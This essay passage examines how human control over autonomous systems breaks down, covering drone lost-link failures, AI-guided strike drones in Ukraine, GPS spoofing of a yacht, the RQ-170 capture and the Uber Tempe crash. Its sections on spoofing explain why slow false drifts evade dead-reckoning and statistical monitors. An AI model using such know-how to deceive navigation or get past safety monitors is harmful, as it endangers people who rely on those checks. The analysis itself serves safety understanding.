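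Treating every lost link as a loss of control would produce many false alarms. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that, after a Pentagon tester graded the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone, Rear Admiral William Shannon objected to a standard that counted a five-hour mission as incomplete if the link dropped for five minutes. Shannon had an interest in a better grade, but the tester's standard does conflate whether the link held with whether the aircraft did its job.

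A drone can also follow its procedure exactly and be destroyed. Air Force Special Operations Command describes an MQ-9 that was drifting left on its take-off run while the pilot steered it back towards the centre line. Then the link failed. The designers, assuming the aircraft would be running straight, had programmed it to continue a take-off by itself once it was moving faster than 50 knots without a signal. It accelerated with the drift uncorrected, left the runway, hit a sign and burned.

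### The Fire Scout near Washington, August 2010

In June 2003, engineers at Webster Field in Maryland deliberately cut the radio link to an earlier version of the MQ-8B Fire Scout, a crewless helicopter. The helicopter flew back to a set spot, landed and shut itself down (SpaceWar, *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown*, 2003).

On 2 August 2010 the Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout at the same place. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the aircraft was supposed to fly a programmed route over the field. The Navy told FlightGlobal (2010) that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The aircraft should have returned to base, but it flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

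The operators moved to a second ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field. This took 20 minutes according to AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), and roughly 30 according to ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011). The Navy said the aircraft never came within 40 miles of the capital. At the speeds those figures imply, it would have needed another 35 to 50 minutes to get there.

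Admiral James Winnefeld, who commanded the air defence of the United States and Canada, was watching from an operations centre. According to the Press Herald, he said the choices were to let the helicopter fly over the capital region, let it run out of fuel and hope it came down in a farmer's field, or shoot it down, possibly over people's homes. Fighter jets were about to take off when the operators regained control. Winnefeld told reporters the military had not been close to shooting.

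The people on the ground knew that the link had gone. The Fire Scout's transponder also signalled lost communications, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), and the Navy stayed in touch with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The transponder code was accurate but misleading, because anyone who knew the lost-link procedure would have inferred that the aircraft was on its way home. Only its track showed otherwise, and even the track was ambiguous at first, since some drones keep to their course for minutes before they turn back. Nobody could tell whether this one would turn later, hold its heading or do something else.

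The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure. The Register, citing a report in Aviation Week, says a command from the ground apparently reached the Fire Scout just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the software dropped the routine. The aircraft was then neither under command nor following its plan. The ICAO standards now rule out that condition, at least on paper. An aircraft with an interrupted link must either return to normal operation or enter the lost-link state, which only an action by the pilot can end.

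If that account is right, it explains why the 2003 test did not reveal the problem. The engineers had cut the link cleanly and kept it cut, so no late command could interfere. The 2010 failure happened while the link was fading and some signals were still getting through. The Navy noted that the MQ-8B fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since 2006, but very few of those hours can have included a command that arrived just as the link was being lost.

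To diagnose the problem sooner, somebody would have had to compare the helicopter's actual track with the one its lost-link routine should have produced, starting as soon as the link failed. This comparison needs only radar and a copy of the plan, so it can be done without a signal from the aircraft. Sakakeeny and colleagues likewise want controllers to know a drone's lost-link route in advance.

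The Navy restricted the Fire Scout's operations and changed its software. It had hoped to resume flights in early September, but FlightGlobal reports that they resumed on 10 October. The operators had been lucky that a second station worked. The Register also describes an MQ-9 over Afghanistan that did not follow its lost-link procedure and flew toward the border. Its operators never regained control, and an American fighter shot it down.

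### Locking on before the jamming starts

Both armies in Ukraine routinely jam each other's drones. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive craft that a pilot steers through a camera on the nose. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. The pilot therefore tends to lose the link in the last seconds of the attack. The link also tends to drop when the drone flies low behind a hill. A steep dive can break it too. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* explains that a steep descent may point the antenna away from the satellites.

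For these drones, returning to base would be a poor response, since any jammer would then defeat them. Ukrainian companies instead sell small modules that finish the attack. CSIS describes how a pilot uses one of the most common, the VGI-9:

1. The pilot enters a PIN, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by live video, with the strength and quality of the signal shown on the screen.
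3. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that fixes height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
4. The pilot searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock.
5. The software steers the drone into the selected point. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance towards a tank's thinner armour.

With a module from another company, The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, while a second flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The hardware costs $50 to $100.

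Developers have extended the range at which software can recognise a target from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in good conditions. One kit, ZIR, locks on from 1 kilometre and can fly a drone by itself for up to 3 kilometres. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex credited such guidance with a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank.

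CSIS puts the success rate at 10 to 20% for manually flown drones and 70 to 80% for guided ones, and calls this a three- to fourfold gain. That is true only if the manual rate is near 20%, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold. CSIS also reports that hitting a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which implies a manual rate near 12% and a larger gain. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in promoting their modules. A hit means only that the drone landed within what pilots call a reasonable radius.

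In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the analyst Kateryna Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of such guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones, but these figures don't show whether it came near a million.

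The growth since then is clearer for one larger model, the Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source for that number, which covers three months. Most of the strikes used AI guidance, so this model alone made at least 5,000 guided strikes, or more than 50 a day. Russia has its own version of the technology in the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets its operators have chosen. It went into serial production in May 2025 (Institute for the Study of War, 2025).

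### What the pilot cannot check after lock-on

A strike drone that loses its link after lock-on and hits the chosen vehicle has done what its operator wanted, as has a Fire Scout that flies home after losing its link. But a strike cannot be undone, and the enemy's jamming determines when the operator's part ends. After that, the operator can no longer confirm that the target is still the right choice.

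This matters more the earlier the link fails. If the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, a jammer with a radius of 300 metres cuts the pilot's link for the last 11 seconds. The remote operator in the nine-second example above would need about that long to respond, given the signal delays of two to three seconds that CSIS reports on these drones. Such a pilot could hardly have called off the attack even over a perfect link, so the jammer removes very little real control. But if the link fails at 1 kilometre, the drone flies alone for 36 seconds, and at 3 kilometres for 108, which is long enough for a pilot with a working link to have stopped it.

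During those seconds the software may start following a different object. It tracks a pattern in an image, and a second truck of the same type may pass in front of the first, or smoke may briefly hide both. The software may also lock onto the wrong object at the start. Mex told Reuters that the system has a memory of cars, motorcycles and other objects, and that if he marks a point from 2 or 3 kilometres away, it adjusts to the car. This helps when there is one car, but if two are close together, the adjustment may determine which one the drone attacks, and at that distance the pilot may not see the difference.

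A civilian may also arrive. The pilot chose the target after looking at what was around it, but the drone responds only to the target. If a family stops beside the truck, the drone stays on course even though the pilot's reasons have changed. From that moment it fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, even if it hits exactly what the pilot selected. The problem is worse when the target is moving, because its surroundings change too. ZIR can engage vehicles at up to 64 kilometres an hour. At that speed a truck travels 640 metres in 36 seconds, so it may be on an empty road when the pilot locks on and in a village when the drone hits it.

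With decoys, the mistake comes before the drone locks on to a target. Both sides put out inflatable tanks and false artillery. CSIS argues that AI helps to expose them, but also lists them among the things that confuse both recognition software and human operators. A pilot who is still watching might notice during the approach that a tank is inflatable. After the link fails, the pilot has neither that close view nor video of the impact. Learning what the drone hit, or where it went if it was among the 20 to 30% that miss, then requires another source, such as a reconnaissance drone outside the jammed area.

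All this assumes that a person picked the target. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike, and Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that people still play a significant part in all the systems in use, especially in choosing targets. But Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets that search for supply trucks by themselves up to 100 miles behind the front, and Rozouvan also lists autonomous detection among the Hornet's functions. These accounts can be consistent with Ukraine's position if operators confirm what the drone finds, but an outsider cannot tell from a wrecked truck whether an operator confirmed the target.

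An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects that operators will keep guiding drones to an area and let software do the searching. He warns that an error during a long flight without an operator, say 200 kilometres, could endanger civilians or the drone's own side. A false navigation signal, like the one that misled the yacht crew in the next section, could cause such an error. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones avoid relying on satellite signals by matching roads, rivers and other terrain to stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

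### Meaningful human command

"Meaningful human control" may be the wrong requirement when a person chooses the target and a machine finishes the attack alone. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase implies a simple machine whose every step is managed by a person. They argue that the human role moves from control to command as machines do more by themselves, and propose judging human command instead.

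The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine, mainly Australian. Command means holding responsibility, authority and accountability, making decisions and leading. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies say they practise "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to the people on the spot ("what not how", in the doctrine). Officers accept that they will lose touch with their subordinates, and they don't consider a platoon out of control just because its radio is dead.

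This describes lost-link procedures well. A drone that is flying home is carrying out an order its operator gave beforehand. Under the proposal, the person who gave the order is also responsible, including for what happens after the link fails. A pilot who locks on from 3 kilometres away in heavy jamming has decided to accept 108 seconds without a view of the target.

An order given beforehand covers only what its author foresaw. Human subordinates can go beyond it because they know what the order was for. A soldier told to destroy a truck will usually understand, without a further order, that a school bus parked beside it affects whether to attack. The guided drone has been given a target but no purpose, so its instructions are nearly the reverse of "what not how". The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples and steers accordingly,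 but does not "understand" the situation as an operator would. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, rating several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. Under the doctrine, trust also depends on competence at the particular task.

Operators can add to the order by limiting the area and the time, as some proposed weapons rules would require, or by having the drone break off when its tracking becomes uncertain. Each addition helps, but someone has to think of it beforehand. The Fire Scout's engineers had written an order for a lost link, but they had apparently not foreseen that a command might arrive while the aircraft was starting to carry out that order.

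This objection matters more the longer the time between the order and its effect. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 1% chance that a civilian comes too close to a target. The risk is about 0.2% over 11 seconds and about 1.8% over 108 seconds. If someone chooses the target two hours before the strike, the risk is about 70%. Command can therefore substitute for control over a few seconds, much as it does for an artillery crew that cannot call back a shell. It is a weak substitute when a drone is searching for its own targets an hour's flight from the person who sent it.

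Mission command also requires more than a good order. Hepworth and colleagues list four functions: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring the situation and progress. A commander can complete the first three before launch but has to do the monitoring while the drone is flying. Jamming prevents this unless another drone is watching the target, and even then the commander may see the school bus arrive and have no way to call off the strike.

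## A yacht steered off course by false GPS signals

Jamming a radio link usually blanks the operator's screen, but a false navigation signal leaves it working normally, so the operator can lose control without noticing. In June 2013 Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, and his students demonstrated this on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht. With the owner's permission, they led it off course in the Mediterranean while the bridge instruments showed it on track.

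A GPS receiver calculates its position from the radio signals of several satellites. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and their format is public, so a transmitter can imitate them and make a receiver report a false position. Engineers call this spoofing. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), the false signals set off no alarms on the yacht.

### How the crew steered off course

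The idea for the test came from the yacht's captain, Andrew Schofield. According to *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth* by Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, he had heard Humphreys describe a similar test on a small drone helicopter and challenged him to try something bigger. The yacht was sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, and the test began about 30 miles off the coast of Italy.

The crew were following a series of straight lines on the chart. Wind and currents push any ship sideways, so the crew regularly compared the GPS position with the planned line and steered back towards it. The researchers made the reported position drift slowly to one side, as a current would. The crew steered the other way, and the chart showed the yacht returning to its line while it was actually moving away. Bhatti and Humphreys report in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the captain kept the displayed position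 within 200 metres of the plan throughout. By the end, the yacht was on a parallel track about 700 metres away.

Accounts differ on whether people on board could tell that the yacht was turning. Humphreys said that "we could all feel it", and the wake was visibly curved. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* says the changes of course were too subtle for the crew to detect, even though they knew about the test. But feeling a turn would have done little to help the crew detect the false signals, because they had ordered the turn themselves to correct for what looked like a current.

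The crew could still set a course, and the yacht still responded to the helm, but they could no longer observe where it was or predict where it would go. Anyone who checked for control by turning the wheel would have concluded that nothing was wrong. An autopilot would have done no better, since Bhatti and Humphreys use the same equations for a person and a machine keeping a ship on course. A crewless boat would also have nobody aboard to look at the wake.

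The test involved a single yacht with a cooperative crew, and the researchers worked from its upper deck. It is therefore much better evidence of how hard such a deception is to notice than of how easily a stranger could carry one out from a distance.

### The gap between prediction and measurement

Navigators have long used dead reckoning to check a ship's position. They start from the last known position and use the ship's compass heading and speed through the water to calculate where it should be now. If GPS gives a very different position, something is wrong. It is hard to decide how large a difference should count, because currents and wind also move the ship and nobody measures them exactly.

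The standard test squares the gap and divides it by the variance that engineers expect when nothing is wrong:

*q* = (measured − predicted)² / expected variance

The expected variance covers errors in both the prediction and the measurement. If those errors follow a normal distribution, *q* exceeds 3.84 in 5% of tests when nothing is wrong, so a monitor that raises an alarm above 3.84 gives a false alarm in those tests.

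Suppose a false signal moves the yacht's reported position sideways by 12 metres in a minute, the rate in one of Bhatti and Humphreys's simulations. On the open sea, unknown currents might already cause 30 metres of uncertainty (one standard deviation), so the score is 12² / 30² = 0.16, far below the threshold. In sheltered water, where the uncertainty is only 5 metres, the same software gives the same drift a score of 12² / 5² = 5.76 and raises an alarm.

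Those scores are correct only if the false drift is the sole departure from the prediction. In practice, ordinary errors add to it or partly cancel it. A single test would detect this drift about 67% of the time in the sheltered water and 7% of the time at sea, barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also far too high for a ship's bridge, because with one test a minute the crew would get three false alarms an hour. Bhatti and Humphreys aim for one a month, which at one test every 250 seconds allows a false alarm in only about 1 test in 10,000. Their test checks the north-south and east-west positions together, which puts the threshold at roughly 18.5. Even the harbour score of 5.76 is below that, so it would not raise an alarm by itself.

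### What it costs to wait

One answer is to collect more evidence. A gap of 12 metres means little once, but a gap of 12 metres in the same direction every minute is suspicious. If the ordinary errors in each minute are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the expected variance by *n*, so the score for a steady drift grows in proportion to the time spent watching:

| Waters | Uncertainty per minute | Score after 1 minute | Time to reach 3.84 | False drift by then |
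|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 30 m | 0.16 | 24 minutes | 288 m |
| Sheltered | 5 m | 5.76 | 1 minute | 12 m |

At sea the alarm comes after the ship has left a 200-metre corridor. The real delay would probably be longer, because a current that pushes a ship east now will probably still do so a minute later, just as the false drift does. Navigation software also estimates the current from the gaps between predicted and GPS positions, so it may treat a steady false drift as a new current and include it in the next prediction, which makes later gaps smaller.

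Bhatti and Humphreys looked for the best interval between tests. If the tests are too close together, no single discrepancy is large enough to stand out, but if they are too far apart, the ship may be in danger before the next one. The researchers measured the deception's success by the chance that a ship passes its safety limit before any alarm, averaged over the possible starting times of the deception. With a limit of 3 kilometres, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the worst-case deception still succeeded about 67% of the time. Its chance of success fell almost to zero only when the limit was 7 kilometres.

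For the yacht, they set a limit of 200 metres to imitate a harbour approach between underwater hazards. The best interval was then about 250 seconds, and the worst-case deception succeeded about 90% of the time. But this scenario combines the narrow margins of a harbour with the uncertain currents of the open sea. The test should do better in calm, sheltered water, as the example above suggests, though a channel with strong and irregular tides might be as bad.

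The researchers later applied their detector to the positions and headings recorded in 2013, when no such detector was running on the bridge. Because the yacht's speed log was broken, they assumed a constant speed of 15 knots. They tried five timings for the tests. In the first stage, when the false drift was half a metre a second, the yacht was 200 metres off its line in just under seven minutes, and the detector gave no alarm before then with any of the five timings. In the second stage they quadrupled the drift, and the detector gave an alarm before the error reached 700 metres with four of the five.

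A detector designed for one pattern of drift could be better at catching it, but an attacker could then choose another pattern. Bhatti and Humphreys therefore used a test that requires no assumptions about the attack. They doubt that any detector using the ordinary navigation sensors on today's ships would catch a subtle deception in time.

Tests for other vehicles have the same problem. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method that added up gaps over time and took 15 seconds to detect a fairly obvious drift of 5 metres a second. By then the error would have been 75 metres, enough to put a car on a different street. Another method, designed for ground vehicles, took three minutes.

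### Sensors that do not share the error

A second answer is to check GPS against something that the false signal does not affect. A spare GPS receiver is useless for this because it picks up the same signal. Ships carry two receivers largely because of an accident involving the cruise liner Royal Majesty in June 1995. On its way from Bermuda to Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, and the unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship drifted 31 kilometres off course. The crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers then made the loss of GPS more obvious on the display, and a second receiver became standard. But Bhatti and Humphreys write that "fraud is different from faults". Those measures address a loose cable, whereas during a deception both receivers work and agree.

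The Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions to one another, isn't an independent check either, since those positions normally come from GPS. Radar is more useful, because if the coastline on the radar doesn't match the chart, the ship is probably not at its GPS position. But tides and imprecise charts often cause mismatches even when the GPS position is correct, so many crews ignore the comparison or don't make it.

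*Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) describes a way to automate this check by calculating a position from radar echoes of the shore and buoys. In one simulated deception, two versions of its detector took 5.8 and 9 minutes to raise the alarm. The method also needs land within radar range, which Bhatti and Humphreys put at 20 kilometres at most, and the White Rose was more than 40 kilometres from land.

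In June 2014 Humphreys's group returned to the yacht with a team from Cornell University, which had built a detector that doesn't depend on currents. It uses two GPS antennas 14 centimetres apart. Genuine signals come from satellites in different parts of the sky, so the small difference in a signal's arrival at the two antennas varies from one satellite to the next. False signals from a single transmitter all come from one direction, so the difference is the same for every signal.

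In the most dramatic test, the yacht's GPS showed it racing towards Libya at hundreds of knots and passing beneath Italy. The detector raised an alarm within 0.4 seconds, before the false position was 50 metres from the true one. That early alarm matters most because the display still looked plausible then, whereas the crew could have recognised an underground course as false without help. Psiaki and colleagues still describe the detector as "finicky". It often lost the signals at the start of an attack, and it missed one attack in which only some of the signals were false.

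No detector catches all spoofing. The Radionavigation Lab's *The Growing Threat of Electronic Warfare in Civilian Airspace* (2025) reports that Humphreys still maintained in 2025 that spoofing is provably undetectable in some circumstances.

### The drone that came down in Iran

Even after an incident, investigators may be unable to tell whether a vehicle was deceived or had a fault. On 29 November 2011, American operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone. Iran announced five days later that it had the aircraft. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan replied that the drone might be one that was flying over western Afghanistan when its operators "lost control" of it, and that they "had been working to determine its status" (ISAF Joint Command's *ISAF releases statement on missing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2011)). Iranian television then showed a drone with little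 visible damage.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that Iran jammed the drone's radio link so that it switched to autopilot, then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that the two places differed in altitude by a few metres, which damaged the drone's underside, and that the broadcast kept the underside covered for this reason.

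American officials blamed a malfunction. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, said the cause was known and Iran had nothing to do with it, but he gave no details (SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn't Down Captured Drone*). Iran Times' *US probe says American pilot may have landed drone in Iran*, citing Fox News, reports that investigators suspected one of the drone's three main data streams had sent wrong information. The operator might then have landed the drone in Iran without knowing where it was. The CIA could not reproduce the fault in its review.

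Officials also argued that the drone's failure to return to base, as it was programmed to do if it lost its link, pointed to a malfunction (Dawn, 2011). This is weak evidence, because the drone's landing in the wrong country fits both explanations. A software fault can stop such a programme from working, as happened with the Fire Scout near Washington, but in the engineer's account the drone did carry out its programme, using a false position.

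Humphreys doubted the Iranian claim because the drone probably had access to encrypted military GPS signals (WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*). His doubt carries some weight, since he studies GPS spoofing and has little reason to play down the danger. However, Robert Densmore, a former electronic warfare specialist in the US Navy, told the Monitor that even modern military GPS is very susceptible to manipulation. The engineer's version seems less likely and depends on one anonymous witness, but the American version is based on an unpublished investigation.

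Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) noted that officials had seen no evidence of hacking but that "it's not clear how they would know". If a false signal and a faulty sensor put the same wrong position on the operator's screen, a record of those positions cannot show which one caused the error. A recording of the raw radio signals might, and the Cornell team's detector kept one. Iran has the RQ-170, so it also has any such recording the aircraft stored on board.

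### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Pilots and ships' crews now regularly encounter false GPS signals, mostly near wars. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, received 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more reports of spoofing. Aircraft in its flight data lost GPS signal 57.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2025 (a provisional figure), compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. These figures count lost signals, so they may not include receivers that kept working with a false one. IATA says that aircraft have enough backup systems to keep flying safely.

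Most global figures on GPS interference at sea come from companies. The shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 ships in the region whose navigation was disrupted within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that some ships' systems placed them at airports or a nuclear power plant. Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, counted only 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, so these totals depend heavily on the method. Windward counted 124,235 affected vessels worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, with an average of 5,131 incidents a day (PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*).

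Researchers usually find spoofing at sea by looking for impossible movements in AIS reports. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) first picks out ships whose positions jump implausibly, then keeps only cases in which several ships jump together from one area to another. The second step removes many errors that affect a single ship, but some false alarms remain in busy waters, for instance when reported positions jump back to port. This method would miss a ship whose reported position crept sideways by 12 metres a minute, because the position would never jump. Its counts therefore mainly cover crude interference that crews are likely to notice themselves.

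A crew that notices a GPS fault can switch to other ways of navigating. Jens Nielsen, the captain of a cargo ship in the Baltic, had no proper GPS signal for a whole day in July 2026, and his autopilot stopped working. He told Dagens PS (*Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön*, 2026) that somebody then has to steer by hand with a magnetic compass, which is irritating and less exact but works. The Swedish Maritime Administration advises ships there to have at least two independent ways of fixing their position.

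In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told crews to practise navigating with radar, landmarks, the stars and dead reckoning. Radar and landmarks only help within range of a coast, so crews far from land have to rely on the stars and dead reckoning. Bhatti and Humphreys warn that a slow enough deception can remain consistent with both.

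## Driverless cars in Tempe and San Francisco

A person supervising a car on a city street often has only two or three seconds to discover an error, while a ship's crew may have hours to discover that their position is wrong. Companies have given this supervisor different jobs. Uber put a safety driver behind the wheel of its test cars to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Cruise removed the driver and had remote staff connect to a car after something went wrong. Waymo's remote staff answer requests that its cars send in unusual situations.

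Each arrangement has failed in public. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. In December 2025, a power cut in the same city left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights.

### The Uber test car

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, well away from the nearest crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental software hit and killed her. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road and keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake.

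The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, had data from the car and a video of the driver. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
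| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an "other" (unknown) object; software predicts that it will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, first predicted to stay still, then to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
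| 1.2 | Bicycle directly in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and software starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Control passes to the driver | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path by combining the object's past positions with a likely goal. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history, and it never recognized that she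 was walking across the road.

Uber's system never classified her as a pedestrian either. Even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's safety drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing this way, and their training covered such encounters. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a check for faults would have found nothing. But the software changed its classification from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle in three seconds, a sign that it hadn't identified the object. A runtime monitor that counted such changes might have slowed the car or warned the driver about three seconds before impact. One crash isn't enough to estimate how many false alarms that monitor would raise on an ordinary evening.

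### Why the car did not brake

When Uber designed the brakes, it put avoiding false alarms ahead of catching every hazard. Its engineers worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that weren't there, so they made it wait one second before acting in an emergency. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

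During that second, the software could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the driver could take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the wait began. After the wait, the software braked if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

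The NTSB's speeds allow a rough calculation of how the one-second wait affected the crash. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 43 mph. Full braking on that road surface could have stopped it in about 21 metres, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Steady braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber limited how fast the braking could increase, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the wait would therefore have changed little unless Uber had also relaxed its braking limits.

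The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a good result, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reached a similar conclusion by driving the same model at a dummy with a bicycle.

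### A driver who was not watching

NTSB investigators studied the view of the road and the car's braking, and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

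The safety driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers record unusual events, but it had logged no input from her just before the crash. Her account was therefore poor evidence of whether she had been supervising the car. The best evidence came from a camera Uber had installed, though supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's weak safety culture contributed. Uber had put two people in each car but later removed one. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails, much as Patriot crews lost vigilance over quiet hours. This driver had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

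Uber's design relied on the driver to act when the software could not avoid a crash by itself, while the driver, by looking away for so long, relied on the software. One crash cannot show how often safety drivers look away, but it does show that a person can be in the driver's seat without supervising the car.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and monitored drivers' attention in real time. It kept Volvo's emergency braking active and changed its own software to retain an object's past positions and account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. According to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That suggests Uber had fixed this fault, but a replay of a known crash is weak evidence of how the software would handle a situation its engineers hadn't foreseen.

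### Drivers who feel in control

It is harder to judge whether a driver who is watching the road has enough control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes an experiment that compared what drivers felt with what they did. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, were mostly students and researchers at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated car along a rural road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. The car held a constant 50 kilometres an hour, and drivers had no pedals.

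The researchers tested two ways of sharing the steering. In "haptic shared control", the car and the driver turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the car's steering as a force. In "traded control", only one of them steers at a time. The car gives way when the driver pushes the wheel hard enough, and gradually takes over again once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

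After one drive without automation, each participant made four drives in each mode, in random order. In every automated drive, the automation failed without warning, steering the car towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected it. Participants had to notice this and correct the steering. After each drive, they rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

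The researchers measured reaction time, steering force, how often drivers intervened, how smoothly the car moved and how close in time it came to hitting the motorcycle. They also measured conflict, meaning how strongly the driver and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions.

With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less peak force and left more time before a possible collision. They also intervened more often, which the researchers had expected because shared control keeps drivers engaged. The researchers found no clear difference in conflict, smoothness, the number of steering reversals or how far the car departed from its planned path. Drivers rated shared control higher for sufficient control, although the researchers treated this comparison as exploratory.

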